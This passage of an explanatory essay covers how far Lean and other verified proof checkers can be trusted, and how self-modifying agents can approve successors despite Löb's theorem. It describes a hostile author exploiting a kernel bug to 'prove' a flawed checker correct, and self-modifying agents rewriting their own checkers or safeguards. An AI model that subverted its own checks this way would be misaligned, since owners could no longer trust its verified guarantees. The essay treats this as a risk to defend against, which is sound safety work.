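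Lean needs more than ZFC because it has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are types. Each universe is a member of the next. Benjamin Werner built a model of a version of Rocq's logic in 1997, and Mario Carneiro built one of Lean's in 2019. Both used inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them form a model of ZFC. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Carneiro's result therefore assumes ZFC plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals for every whole number n.

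Carneiro's 2019 proof was about Lean 3. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* warns that the proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, which added nested types and a new rule for comparing records, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

Werner also showed how to carry out set theory inside type theory. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Werner's paper gives mathematicians "some reassurance" that they can translate their work from set theory to type theory and back. This reassurance is about Lean's logic and doesn't cover whether the kernel's code follows that logic.

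Even a small part of Lean's logic can prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM $\vdash$ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) gives a proof that uses only two of Lean's universes and the principle that every statement is either true or false. So ZF can't prove that this part of Lean is consistent, unless ZF is inconsistent. If this part of Lean is consistent, then whenever it proves that a computation never produces some result, the computation never does. One statement it proves of this kind is that a search through ZF's proofs never finds a contradiction. If ZF proved this part of Lean consistent, ZF could therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

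### Why equal consistency is not enough

Two systems are equiconsistent if a contradiction in either one would lead to a contradiction in the other. Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) argue that this equiconsistency isn't a good enough reason to believe what Lean proves. ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and a proof in that second system would hardly convince anyone.

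They imagine a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. No finite calculation could refute this conjecture if it were false, so Lean's consistency alone would not guarantee that the conjecture is true, as with the Gödel machine's mistaken search for a contradiction.

Bresolin and Mamino prove a closer connection, that Lean's logic and ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Their argument goes from set theory to Lean through Werner's model, and back through Carneiro's. For each model, they have to show that its whole numbers behave like the ordinary ones. They wrote a Lean proof of this for Werner's model.

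Lean can construct a model of ZFC in which the statement "ZFC is inconsistent" is true, because the model contains extra "numbers" that do not correspond to any real proof. A translation that used those numbers could turn a true statement into a false one.

The result covers most theorems that an agent would want to prove about its own code, because whole numbers can encode programs and data. An owner who believes what set theory proves about whole numbers can therefore believe what Lean's logic proves about them.

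### The main verified checkers

In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to verify HOL Light. He proved in ordinary HOL Light that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not do the same for the full logic, so for that proof he added an axiom that provides a much larger type. He also translated the kernel's code, about 400 lines of OCaml, into HOL and proved that it follows the logic's rules.

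The translation left out some awkward features of OCaml. According to Hales, a program could alter the text inside a finished theorem so that the theorem stated something nobody had proved. OCaml also has a feature that gets around the type system, on which Milner's design depends. Researchers closed these gaps by verifying a HOL kernel written in CakeML, a language with an exact mathematical definition. A later system, Candle, uses CakeML's verified compiler to extend the guarantee for a version of HOL Light down to machine code.

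Jared Davis wrote another prover, Milawa, with a much weaker logic than HOL. Davis and Magnus Myreen then used the proof assistant HOL4 to show that Milawa proves only true statements, and their proof also covers the machine code. A user can replace Milawa's checker with a faster one by first proving, in the current checker, that the new one accepts only what the original rules can prove. Such a proof only compares two checkers and doesn't have to show that the original rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

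MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a checker for most of Rocq's logic that its developers wrote and verified in Rocq. They assume that calculations in this logic always finish. Rocq could not prove this about its own full logic, because that would imply the logic is consistent. To run such a checker, Rocq can translate it into an ordinary programming language. *Metamath Zero* (2019) objects that this approach leaves large gaps, because the user has to trust both the translation and the compiler for that language.

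With AI, closing such gaps may take much less work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code to prove that one stage of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq, preserves a program's meaning. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took roughly 96 hours, with humans guiding the AI but writing none of the proof. The AI used as a template a 5,300-line proof for a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months.

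| Project | What the proof shows | Proof assistant | Main assumption | Lowest layer covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light proof | The logic is consistent and the kernel follows it | HOL Light | A much larger type exists | A translation of the OCaml code |
| Milawa | Milawa proves only true statements | HOL4 | HOL4's logic is sound | Machine code |
| Candle | Candle's theorems are true in every model of HOL | HOL4 | A large enough collection of sets exists | Machine code |
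| MetaRocq | The checker follows Rocq's typing rules | Rocq | Calculations in Rocq's logic always finish | The checker's Rocq code |
| lean4lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's typing rules (unfinished) | Lean | For consistency, set theory with inaccessible cardinals | The checker's Lean code |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | Lean | The set theory is consistent | The checker's Lean code |
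| con-ron | It carries out con-leche's checking algorithm | Lean | As for con-leche, plus a correct model of Rust | The checker's Rust code |

The projects that reach machine code still depend on a correct description of the processor and on working hardware.

### The state of lean4lean

Carneiro has worked on verifying lean4lean for several years. The project includes a formal description of Lean's logic and an incomplete proof that the checker follows it. The checker can check all of Mathlib and, according to Carneiro, takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The attempt to verify the checker has exposed one soundness bug in Lean, which the developers fixed.

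When Carneiro described the project, the largest gap in the theory was inductive types, which include nested types and most other types that Lean users declare. The Collatz bug was in this unverified part, and lean4lean had the same bug. De Moura says anyone trying to finish the proof would have found it. That seems likely, but the partial proof gave no protection against the bug in the meantime.

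In October 2026, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On 3 December, Breitner reported rumours that the theory of Lean's logic was finished, but only by AI, and not yet published. De Moura considers this work important because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's code. A completed proof would therefore provide substantial evidence about the official kernel's design.

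### From a verifying checker to con-leche

In the summer of 2026, Breitner thought waiting for lean4lean might take too long. He first tried to build what he calls a "verifying" checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory instead of being proved correct itself.

For example, Lean's checker can replace the expression `(fun x => x + x) 3`, a doubling function applied to 3, with `3 + 3`. A verifying checker would also have to prove that both expressions stand for the same set. When it assigned a type to an expression, it would have to prove that the expression's set is a member of the type's set. A bug in the ordinary checking code would then do no harm, because the set-theoretic proof would fail.

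On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build this into a copy of nanoda. After a few weeks, the modified copy could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. It had to build and keep a large number of set-theoretic statements and repeat some type checks. For instance, before replacing the doubling function applied to 3 with its result, it needed a proof that 3 belongs to the set on which the function works. Knowing which set the whole expression belongs to wasn't enough to recover this. Breitner called the extra work a "certification tax" and gave up on the design.

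His next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every file it could accept, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. De Moura reports that two of Anthropic's Claude models, Fable and Opus, wrote the checker and its proof in Lean under Breitner's heavy supervision.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, based on Carneiro's model of Lean's logic. An environment is all the definitions and theorems the checker has accepted so far. It cannot contain a proof of False, because False is not true in the model. The theorem connects the program's verdict directly with truth in a model, so it covers both the logic and the code. For example, it answers doubts about Lean's rules for nested types and about whether they were programmed correctly.

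Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that the set theory it uses for the model is consistent. Nobody could prove this assumption in Lean, because combining such a proof with Carneiro's model would prove Lean's consistency within Lean, which is impossible if Lean is consistent.

Con-leche is fast even though it is verified. On Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

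The theorem is about con-leche's Lean code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still produce a wrong verdict. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, implements the same checking algorithm. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in the compilers or runtimes of both languages.

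That is a good reason to run both checkers, but they share an algorithm and the theorem about it. If the theorem's definition of a model were wrong, for example, con-ron would not provide an independent check.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much code in a day, but people could run checkers on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported these results the same evening:

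| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Declined to check the proof |

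The two older versions declined the proof rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one of the types in it. This doesn't conflict with con-leche's theorem, which is only about files that con-leche accepts. But an owner who requires a verified checker's approval may sometimes have to wait for a newer version.

A new version also needs a new proof. De Moura says that as the official kernel's logic becomes simpler, Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and repairing its proof.

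The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the result. Experts had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported file. The communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof, and said that con-leche and con-ron addressed concerns that the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic. They described the guarantee as "relative to set theory".

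### How much the circle supports

This evidence is somewhat circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, and the official kernel checked that proof. People then used con-leche to confirm a theorem that the official kernel had also accepted. Sutherland also used Claude Code to run the checks. Hales acknowledged in 2014 that proving HOL correct in HOL carries "the evident dangers of self-justification".

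An accidental error would still be unlikely to go undetected. Suppose the Riemann proof contains a mistake and con-leche accepts the proof because of a bug in its Lean code. If con-leche's correctness theorem is stated correctly and its assumption is true, the bug makes the theorem false. Claude's proof of the theorem must then also contain a mistake, and the official kernel must have accepted it anyway. For the mistake in the Riemann proof to go undetected, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean must all have accepted that proof too.

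These coincidences would be very unlikely, because the two proofs are about unrelated subjects and an honest mistake rarely triggers a kernel bug. The circle is therefore good evidence against an ordinary programming mistake in con-leche.

An accidental mistake in the statement of con-leche's theorem is more plausible, because it doesn't require a bug in any checker. If the formal definition of "accepts" didn't match what the program does, the proof could be valid but not apply to the program. People have to read that definition, just as they have to read the definition of "total spent" in a theorem about the spending cap. De Moura says one aim of the even simpler kernels now in development is to make their specifications easier to validate.

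A hostile author could deliberately get a false theorem past both checkers. Suppose the author knows of a bug in the official kernel that makes False provable. The author could write a new checker with a hidden flaw and use the bug to "prove" the checker correct, and the official kernel would accept the proof. Both checkers would then accept a false theorem whose proof exploits the kernel's bug and the new checker's flaw. The owner would think a verified checker had confirmed the theorem, although one bug in the official kernel had made the deception possible.

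Even after Lean's developers fixed the bug in the official kernel, the flawed checker would continue to accept false theorems until someone rechecked its correctness proof with the corrected kernel.

Nothing suggests that Claude did this with con-leche. Its code is public, Breitner supervised the work closely, and nanoda's approval of the Riemann proof doesn't depend on con-leche. But the possibility matters more for an agent that changes its own code. If the agent may write the checker, its correctness proof, and the proofs it examines, one exploitable bug could compromise all three. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warn that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut". Even if that is too strong, an owner shouldn't let the agent choose a new checker solely because the old one accepts the new one's correctness proof.

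An owner can make this attack much harder by also checking the correctness proof with other proof checkers. Researchers automatically translated the correctness proof for HOL Light's kernel into two other proof assistants, HOL Zero and HOL4, and rechecked it there. Hales concluded that this made the dangers of self-justification minimal. He accepted that hardware can still fail, but considered formal proofs "orders of magnitude more reliable than traditionally refereed papers". For con-leche, an owner could at least run nanoda on the correctness proof, since nanoda rejected most of the known exploits against the official kernel.

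Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory, to produce a Lean checker with a correctness proof outside Lean. This might also make it possible to translate Lean proofs about whole numbers into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle could check. They call this a "nontrivial endeavor" and aren't sure that it would be practical. If it worked, a hostile author would need bugs in both Lean and Isabelle that let through the same false theorem.

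## Approving a successor that relies on the same checker

An agent that wants to replace itself has to judge its successor using only its current formal system, without the other checkers and stronger axioms that an owner can use to test a proof checker.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that faces this task. A part of the agent called the suggester proposes an action and a proof, which the agent checks in a formal system T, such as the set theory ZFC. The agent takes the action if the proof shows that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. Otherwise it takes the default. The agent doesn't need to trust the suggester, just as a user of proof-carrying code doesn't need to trust the program's author.

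If T's theorems are true, this agent does at least as well as the default action, because it departs from the default only when T proves that the alternative is no worse. Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor that works the same way, with a better suggester and the same system T. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either take its default action or do something that T proves to be no worse. To conclude that the successor's choices will be no worse, the agent has to infer that an action is no worse from the fact that T proves it is. The agent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to make this inference inside T.

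A reflection principle is a claim, made inside a formal system, that a given formal system proves only true statements. The agent needs T to prove a reflection principle about T itself.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "T proves P". The reflection principle for a single statement P is then □P → P. In 1955, M. H. Löb published a proof that T can prove this only if it already proves P:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

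The proof relies on three facts about any formal system with enough arithmetic:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q, because anyone can join the two proofs and add a step of modus ponens.
- T proves □P → □□P, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

It also needs a self-referential sentence like Gödel's. Let S be a sentence that T can prove equivalent to □S → P, or "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P. T can then prove each of these lines:

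1. S → (□S → P), from the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □S → □□S, which is the third fact.
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → P, from line 5 and the assumption that T proves □P → P.
7. S, because line 6 is equivalent to S.
8. □S, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

If P is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T is consistent".

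Suppose the spending agent considers a routine r that approves every request. T proves that r breaks the cap. Suppose T also proved "if T proves that r keeps the cap, then r keeps the cap". T would then prove that it does not prove that r keeps the cap. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. The agent therefore can't prove in T that any routine proved in T to keep the cap does keep it, even though the owner may reasonably believe this.

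Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which can approve successors of their own kind again and again, as a tile repeats across a floor. A consistent T can prove the reflection principle only for statements it already proves, where the principle adds nothing. This limit isn't evidence that T proves anything false.

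The problem also extends beyond formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same reasoning to "the agent knows P" and "the agent believes P". Most standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy versions of the three facts, and they become inconsistent if they also allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this.

### Can one proof cover all later rewrites?

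As Schmidhuber argues, a proof of a target theorem already accounts for all the later rewrites that the first rewrite leads to. But his argument doesn't establish whether the machine can find such a proof.

The machine can approve a successor if T can work out the successor's behaviour directly. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the successor is a short loop that presses the lever forever. The loop contains no proof searcher, so T only has to trace its instructions and add up the rewards. The same is true of a successor that makes a fixed list of later changes, because T can examine each change.

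The obstacle appears when the successor will choose later rewrites by searching for proofs in T. The present machine can't predict which proofs the successor will find. It can establish only that every later rewrite will have a proof, and it can't infer from this that the rewrites will be good. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine can't justify switching to another Gödel machine that uses the same formal system.

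An agent often has little choice about this, because the most useful successors are the ones it can't predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for the problem of trusting a future self to pursue the same goals without predicting exactly what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a report on the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the aim is to ensure that an AI system that repeatedly improves itself stays aligned with human interests.

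Even Schmidhuber's example of a modest improvement, doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, is harder to justify than it looks. Suppose the only benefit is that the machine finds later rewrites sooner. That helps if the rewrites are good, but if T proves false target theorems, the machine will make its mistakes sooner, and T can't rule this out in general. The speedup is easier to justify if it also has a benefit that doesn't depend on later proofs, such as leaving more time for the program that earns rewards.

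Fallenstein and Soares point out a second difficulty, which affects even a switch to a program with no proof searcher. A target theorem holds only if switching is strictly better than continuing. If T were inconsistent, the machine might continue its search, find a faulty proof and happen to install the best possible program. T can't prove that this won't happen, so they argue that it can't prove any action strictly better than continuing. This conclusion is too strong for the lever case. If every step of delay loses a reward that the machine can never recover, switching now is better than anything a later proof could lead to, even by luck.

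If the successor has a fixed lifetime, it has time to read only finitely many proofs, and a consistent T can in principle show, one by one, that none of them proves 0 = 1. But there are far too many possible proofs to check individually, as in the set-up phase of AIXI(t,l).

### The procrastination paradox

By Löb's theorem, T would become inconsistent if a designer gave it the reflection principle as an axiom. An example from Fallenstein and Soares illustrates the practical harm. An agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, at any time. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave it for the next step, when it will be in the same situation. It presses the button by default, and leaves it only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed.

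The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will press it. The reflection principle allows the agent to assume that whatever the next version proves is true. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

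The argument requires only enough trust in the next version, so it can also apply to agents that do not use formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including one that used probabilities, failed because of versions of it. *Embedded Agency* describes agents that trust their future selves without a reason as usually consistent but unsound.

An agent that uses plain ZFC doesn't have this problem. It can't prove that leaving the button unpressed is safe, so it presses it. The Löbian obstacle is useful here, and a good way around it has to let the agent approve safe successors without bringing the paradox back.

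A comment on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the agent's reasoning to an induction with no base case. Each version relies on the next, but there is no last version. With a deadline of 30 days, the version on day 30 has no later version to rely on and has to press the button, so earlier versions can safely leave it to that one. A deadline is a sensible solution for a single task, but it is less suitable for an agent whose owner wants it to keep running and improving indefinitely.

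### Chains of formal systems

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to have each successor use a weaker formal system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the reflection principle for $T_n$. $T_7$ then proves that whatever $T_6$ proves is true, so an agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these systems are consistent if ZFC plus the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is consistent.

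The last successor in the chain still has all of ZFC, which is enough to prove almost any theorem about software. But it has no weaker system to give a successor of its own, so the agent can replace itself only seven times. A designer could start with $T_{1,000,000}$ instead, or with a system that combines every $T_n$ and lets the agent choose n later, but the number of replacements would still be finite.

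In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of proving power that the designer sets at the start.

One way to build an endless chain is to let $U_n$ consist of ordinary arithmetic and one extra axiom: "If none of the first n possible proofs derives a contradiction in ZFC, then $U_{n+1}$ is consistent." $U_n$ can check the first n proofs by a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, none of them derives a contradiction, so $U_n$ proves that $U_{n+1}$ is consistent.

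If ZFC is consistent, so is every $U_n$, even though each system proves the next one consistent and there is no last system. Suppose proof number N derived a contradiction in ZFC. From $U_N$ onwards, the condition in the extra axiom would be false, so the axiom would add nothing to arithmetic and the systems would be consistent. The extra axiom of $U_{N-1}$ would therefore be true, then that of $U_{N-2}$, and so on back to the first system. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so the system "ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent" proves that no $U_n$ ever reaches a contradiction. That system is consistent if ZFC is, and a consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot prove a false statement of that kind, so every $U_n$ is consistent.

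If a proof system is consistent, any "never" statement it proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares use an endless chain of systems for statements of this form, such as the claim that, up to any given time, the AI system has not destroyed the world. A statement that the AI never exceeds a spending cap would also qualify. The claim that someone eventually presses a button is not a "never" statement, so the chain doesn't support the reasoning that led to procrastination.

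Fallenstein and Soares also turn a comparison of rewards into a "never" statement. Let the reward at step t be between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma_t$ be a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, so that the factors have a finite sum. Write $u_t(a)$ for the reward at step t after action a, and $u_t(d)$ for the reward after the default action. Action a is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all m and n,

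$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,u_t(d)$$

The second sum is the most the agent could still earn after step m. If a were worse than the default, the inequality would fail for some m and n, and a finite calculation would show this, provided that the rewards, the discount factors and their total are computable rational numbers.

Each system in the endless chain proves only that the next one is consistent. None of the $U_n$ can prove that ZFC is consistent, so none can prove in general that the condition in every later axiom will hold, and a person has to accept that on grounds outside the chain.

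### An implementation in a proof assistant

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes software that carries out this kind of reasoning in the proof assistant HOL4. Ramana Kumar later published the false Collatz disproof of 2026. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that researchers had done little practical work on describing a proof system inside itself, and that theory alone might give them a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties were.

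The software uses two copies of higher-order logic (HOL). Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic, written so that theorems about it can be proved in outer HOL. Researchers had already proved in outer HOL that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar added about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script, to build a model in which a given statement means the same as it does in outer HOL. So if the statement is provable in inner HOL, it is true in that model and therefore in outer HOL.

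Building the model behind this conclusion requires an extra assumption in outer HOL, that some type is as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Inner HOL lacks this assumption, so although outer HOL can prove inner HOL sound, inner HOL can't do the same for another copy with its own strength.

Fallenstein and Kumar then extend the method to many replacements. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system may install version v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of

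$$\forall t.\ \mathrm{LCA}(t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$$

If such a proof exists, the reflection principle gives this statement in outer HOL:

$$\forall t.\ \mathrm{LCA}(t+1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t, v)$$

Suppose someone has verified the first version, $v_0$, except for its replacement mechanism. For $v_0$ to be safe for t + 1 updates, every version it might install must be safe for t updates. The reflection principle guarantees this if LCA(t + 1) is true. So for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, $v_0$), which is the same kind of statement that $v_0$ requires of its successors. Each use of the principle uses up one inaccessible cardinal, but each installation also leaves one fewer update to cover. Later versions can use the same argument, and no version has to specify how many updates remain, as an agent that uses $T_7$ must.

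The owner has to accept LCA(t) for every t to conclude that $v_0$ is safe no matter how many updates follow. Fallenstein and Kumar show that assuming the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity, would be more than enough. An owner who already relies on Lean would not be accepting much more, even if these assumptions sound extravagant, because Carneiro's model of Lean's logic also requires n inaccessible cardinals for every n.

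The engineering was harder than the theory had suggested. MIRI reports that the main difficulties came from polymorphism, the feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types. MIRI described toy agents that reason this way as the next goal, so the software showed that the logic works but did not include a self-modifying agent.

### Trust based on probability

Another response to Löb's theorem is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

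Logical induction, a method from 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader using a fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In the long run, this produces a kind of self-trust. Given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, the method already assigns it about 90% or more.

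Self-referential sentences no longer cause a contradiction. Take the sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the method determined with certainty that the probability was below 50%, it would have to assign the sentence a high probability. Instead, the probability settles so close to 50% that the method can't determine which side it is on.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. They do not establish when the probabilities become reliable or that any particular successor is safe. Instead of requiring a proof, an agent could install any rewrite to which it assigns a probability of safety above 99.9%. But an agent that examines thousands of rewrites is likely to install some whose probability of safety it has overestimated.

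*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues still described research on the obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

Demski and colleagues ask instead when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself. One of their results is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do after every possible observation. They assume the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

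Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later version. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time. Their first theorem about such an agent assumes that its choices already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then explore weaker assumptions, including one about how well the agent can anticipate its own later choices. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, finds that an error in this anticipation carries over to the final result without growing. Unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, it remains a permanent obstacle.

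These results are mathematical sketches, as Demski and colleagues say. They could help explain why an agent would leave its safeguards alone, but they don't give the owner of the spending agent a way to check a new routine.

### Keeping the checker fixed

The owner may not need an agent that can approve its successors in general terms. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simpler rule for the operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. A new version must come with a proof that it is safe until it next calls the replacement mechanism. A text comparison then confirms that the new version either keeps the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it.

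The proof doesn't have to cover what later versions will do, since each of them will need its own proof. For the spending agent, each new routine would need a proof that if the total is at most 100 when the routine starts, it stays at most 100 until the next installation. If the total is within the cap when the first routine starts, and the installer always passes on the correct total, the cap holds through any number of rewrites.

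The argument about the whole series still assumes that T's theorems are true. But the owner makes this assumption once, outside T, and the agent never has to prove it. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't limit how many times the agent can change its routine.

The agent can install a new program for finding proofs without proving anything about it, as long as that program can't write to the checker or the installer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a similar restriction, in which a second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

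A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research on tiling, also favours a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The commenter accepts that the obstacle matters for an AI system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but says a system with a fixed meta level might still become very powerful and might be easier to prove useful things about.

Checking each version separately suits rules that an agent must obey at every moment, because the proof about one version only has to cover the time until the next version takes over. A Gödel machine's target theorem compares rewards over the machine's whole life, so its proof has to cover later versions too. Separate checks won't prove that a new way of planning will lead to better rewrites years from now.

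### Replacing checker A with checker B

An owner may want a faster checker, and the agent may be able to write one. Suppose the current checker, A, accepts axioms and steps of modus ponens. The agent proposes a new checker, B, which also lets a proof go directly from "p", "if p then q" and "if q then r" to "r".

Take the small formal system about payments, with an extra axiom that the owner receives a notice if the routine refuses request 7. B accepts a proof of four lines, which A would need five lines to match:

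| Statement | Reason in B's proof | Reason in A's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Request 7 is over the limit | Axiom | Axiom |
| If request 7 is over the limit, the routine refuses it | Axiom | Axiom |
| If the routine refuses request 7, the owner receives a notice | Axiom | Axiom |
| The routine refuses request 7 | (No such line) | Modus ponens |
| The owner receives a notice | Shortcut | Modus ponens |

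The same translation works for every proof that B accepts. A simple program, f, copies each ordinary line and replaces each shortcut with two steps of modus ponens. By induction on the number of lines, a B proof with n lines becomes an A proof with at most 2n lines. The agent therefore has to prove this theorem, for every file x and every statement P:

$$B \text{ accepts } x \text{ as a proof of } P \ \Rightarrow\ A \text{ accepts } f(x) \text{ as a proof of } P$$

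The payment system is too simple to express this theorem, so A must also support a logic that can describe files and programs. The agent must prove the theorem about B's actual code as well as its rules. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, describes comparable work on a HOL kernel written in CakeML.

If A accepts the agent's proof, the installer can replace A with B. The agent's theorem is not a claim that anything A or B proves is true, so Löb's theorem does not rule out such a proof. The agent's theorem is also a "never" statement, because a single file for which the translation fails would refute it. If A's logic is consistent and A's code works correctly, the agent's theorem is true, and B is as trustworthy as A.

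The owner should keep a copy of A after approving B. A bug in A could have let through a false theorem about B, as could happen with con-leche and Lean's official kernel. But f is an ordinary program, so the owner can use it to translate any important proof that B accepts, then check the result with A. This would be slow, but the owner could do it overnight, or only for rewrites that control a lot of money. It would catch many mistakes in B, though not a bug that A and B share.

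Milawa uses this rule when it replaces its proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a different rule, which would require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Such a proof might be easier to find if the new checker works so differently that nobody knows how to translate its proofs. But Löb's theorem is an obstacle when B uses the same logic as A, so even an exact copy of A would fail unless the owner added a stronger assumption, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. Under Milawa's rule, an exact copy passes immediately because f can leave every file as it is.

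Neither rule lets B prove anything that A's logic can't already prove. This is obvious for Milawa's rule. Under the other rule, A's logic already proves that whatever B accepts is true. If B accepts a proof of P, A's logic can prove by a finite calculation that B accepts it, and therefore proves P. The owner still has to judge any new axiom, such as one about a new payment service.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a rule like Milawa's to a programming language that can change its own interpreter. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean, that it extends the language without altering what already works. For example, the system accepts a change that makes `(2 3 4)` multiply the three numbers and give 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6.

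Amin calls the part that accepts or rejects changes a gate, which can be fixed or changeable. In the changeable version, the gates form a tower, and a program can alter a gate's rules only if the gate above it accepts the change. The rules can then improve, but if the tower has finitely many levels, someone still has to decide who may alter the top gate. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

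## How self-improving AI systems approve their changes today

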